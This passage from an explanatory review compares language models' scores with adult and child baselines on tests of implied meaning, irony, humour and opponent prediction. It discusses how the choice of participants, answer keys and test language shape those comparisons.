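Scores this high also raise doubts about the answer key. In one item that GPT-4o got wrong with every main prompt, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The keyed answer is that the teacher thinks the pupil is not very clever. But the teacher might sincerely believe that the pupil is cleverer than her exam result suggests. Sato and colleagues suspect that some items have no definite answer. If so, a model that improves from 95% to 100% may only be matching the test writers' judgments more closely.

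### Dialogue from television comedies

Cao and colleagues also wrote harder items based on *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language answered the items in that language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with English first and Chinese second.

| | Humour | Irony | Maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 / 67 | 85 / 90 | 79 / 91 |
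| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 / 85 | 95 / 95 | 87 / 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 / 78 | 85 / 78 | 65 / 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 / 42 | 50 / 85 | 52 / 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 / 10 | 48 / 35 | 47 / 23 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than the native speakers in five of the six comparisons, and the sixth was nearly a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had mixed results, and the other six models did worse than the speakers in all six. Each test has only 20 items in each language, so one item is worth five points and the smaller differences mean little.

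The humour scores are especially hard to interpret. The correct answer is the punchline from the original script, which native speakers chose only about two-thirds of the time. Gemini may be better at picking the line a comedy writer would find funny, or it may have memorised the scripts. The researchers changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes to make recall less likely, but kept the wording of the dialogue.

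Literal interpretations made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of people's. But this comparison combines all eight models, and Gemini made only 24 of their 726 mistakes on the English dialogue. Averaged over the three tests, 47% of Gemini's English mistakes were literal, compared with 42% of people's. In Chinese the figures were 17% and 15%. Being too literal therefore seems to be mainly a problem with the weaker models.

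Gemini's overall English score depends on how much each test counts. Cao and colleagues give all 11 tests equal weight, which produces a score of 93%. Counting every item equally would lower it to about 88%, because 718 of the 943 items are short replies that the model has to classify as meaning yes or no, and it got 86% of those right.

### Predicting an opponent's next move

Some of the latest evidence on mental states comes from games in which a player has to use a prediction about someone else. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 67 adults and several models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, who chooses whether to inspect, and took account of what the employee would expect it to do. An employee who can predict inspections earns more.

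On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.55 and GPT-5 earned 0.53, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.37, mostly because it almost always shirked. When asked to predict the employer's choice before each move, it earned 0.56, so it could apparently make useful predictions but did not use them unless prompted.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people against all three computer opponents, which differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned. People's average score fell by 0.032 points a round with each extra step the opponent reasoned, while GPT-5's rose by 0.057.

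The conditions favoured GPT-5, though. People had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, whereas GPT-5 was given a written record of them and could reason before answering. People also faced all three opponents one after another, while each run of the model faced only one. The results show that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent's strategy, but they don't show that it would beat people who had notes and time to think.

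Neither of these 2026 studies tested the strongest models available by the end of that year, but their results show that some models can match or beat groups of adults on written questions about implied meaning and in simple prediction games. There is less evidence about whether models use the same skills in long conversations, where nobody provides a list of possible meanings.

### How the choice of adults changes the result

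Adult scores depend heavily on who takes the test and whether they pay attention. For its false-belief test, EPITOME had 1,156 people read a story online, then excluded 513 of them for wrongly answering a question about where an object was at the start or end of the story. The remaining adults scored 83%, compared with 74% for text-davinci-002. If the 513 had stayed in and guessed between the two locations, the adult average would have been about 68%, which is below the model's score.

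Leaving these people out is reasonable if researchers want to know what an attentive adult can do, but less suitable if they want to predict how often a typical person would misunderstand a message. The same rule would be hard to apply to a model. If a person forgets where the object is, their results are left out of the average, whereas a model that makes this mistake gets the item wrong.

Recruitment can cause problems too. Jones and colleagues first tested scalar implicature on people recruited online, but had to exclude 70% of them and start again with students. The native speakers in Cao's study all came from the University of Cambridge. In Kang (2026), *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, 32 people began the test, but only 20 finished it and passed the attention checks. Those 20 averaged 92%, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini and 81% for Gemini-flash-1.5,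 but the differences were not significant.

Kang's study included Manner, which the Conversational Violations Test leaves out. One item says that intruders "were the reason behind the passing of the victims", an oddly indirect way of saying they killed them. Even attentive adults chose the intended meaning of such items only 79% of the time.

Some of that disagreement is cultural. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their items reflect Western norms, and Jouravlev suggests that Russian speakers may interpret indirect requests differently because they tend to speak more directly. The Japanese adults in Okanda's study disagreed about whether an honest but rude answer was wrong. A model used in many countries may need several adult baselines, since agreeing with one group could mean misunderstanding another.

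The models' scores also depend on the language of the test. In Cao's study, the four models from American developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four Chinese models averaged 67% and 71%. Had the test been only in English, the two groups would have appeared to perform about equally well.

Reporting how adults' scores are spread would avoid treating the average as a pass mark. Text-davinci-002 scored below the adult average on the Strange Stories but still did better than 36% of participants. On thoughts about thoughts, it did better than only 16%. These percentages are easier to interpret than calling a model above or below "human level".

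### When children are still the better comparison

Most children's tests are now too easy to distinguish between strong models. GPT-4 was already close to perfect on the Strange Stories in 2023. A model that got all 25 items right on the Conversational Violations Test could still have an underlying success rate as low as 87%, so a good model and an excellent one could get the same score.

Adults are a better reference for a chatbot that mainly serves adults, because the practical question is whether it understands its users as well as another adult would. But changing the age group doesn't solve the problem of construct validity, since a test may still measure something different in a model than in people.

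A child baseline remains useful for BabyLMs, partly because adult tests may be too hard for them. GPT-2 scored no better than chance on Hu's items, and if every small model scores at chance, the test cannot show which has learned more. Children's tests leave more room for small models' scores to differ.

Children's answers are also useful for judging a system that talks to children, but the test should be how well the system predicts those answers, not whether it outscores the children. A tutoring system for eight-year-olds should be able to predict that most adults take "some" to mean "not all", and that many of its pupils may not. Researchers could test this by asking the model how a child of a given age would understand a sentence, then comparing its prediction with children's actual answers.
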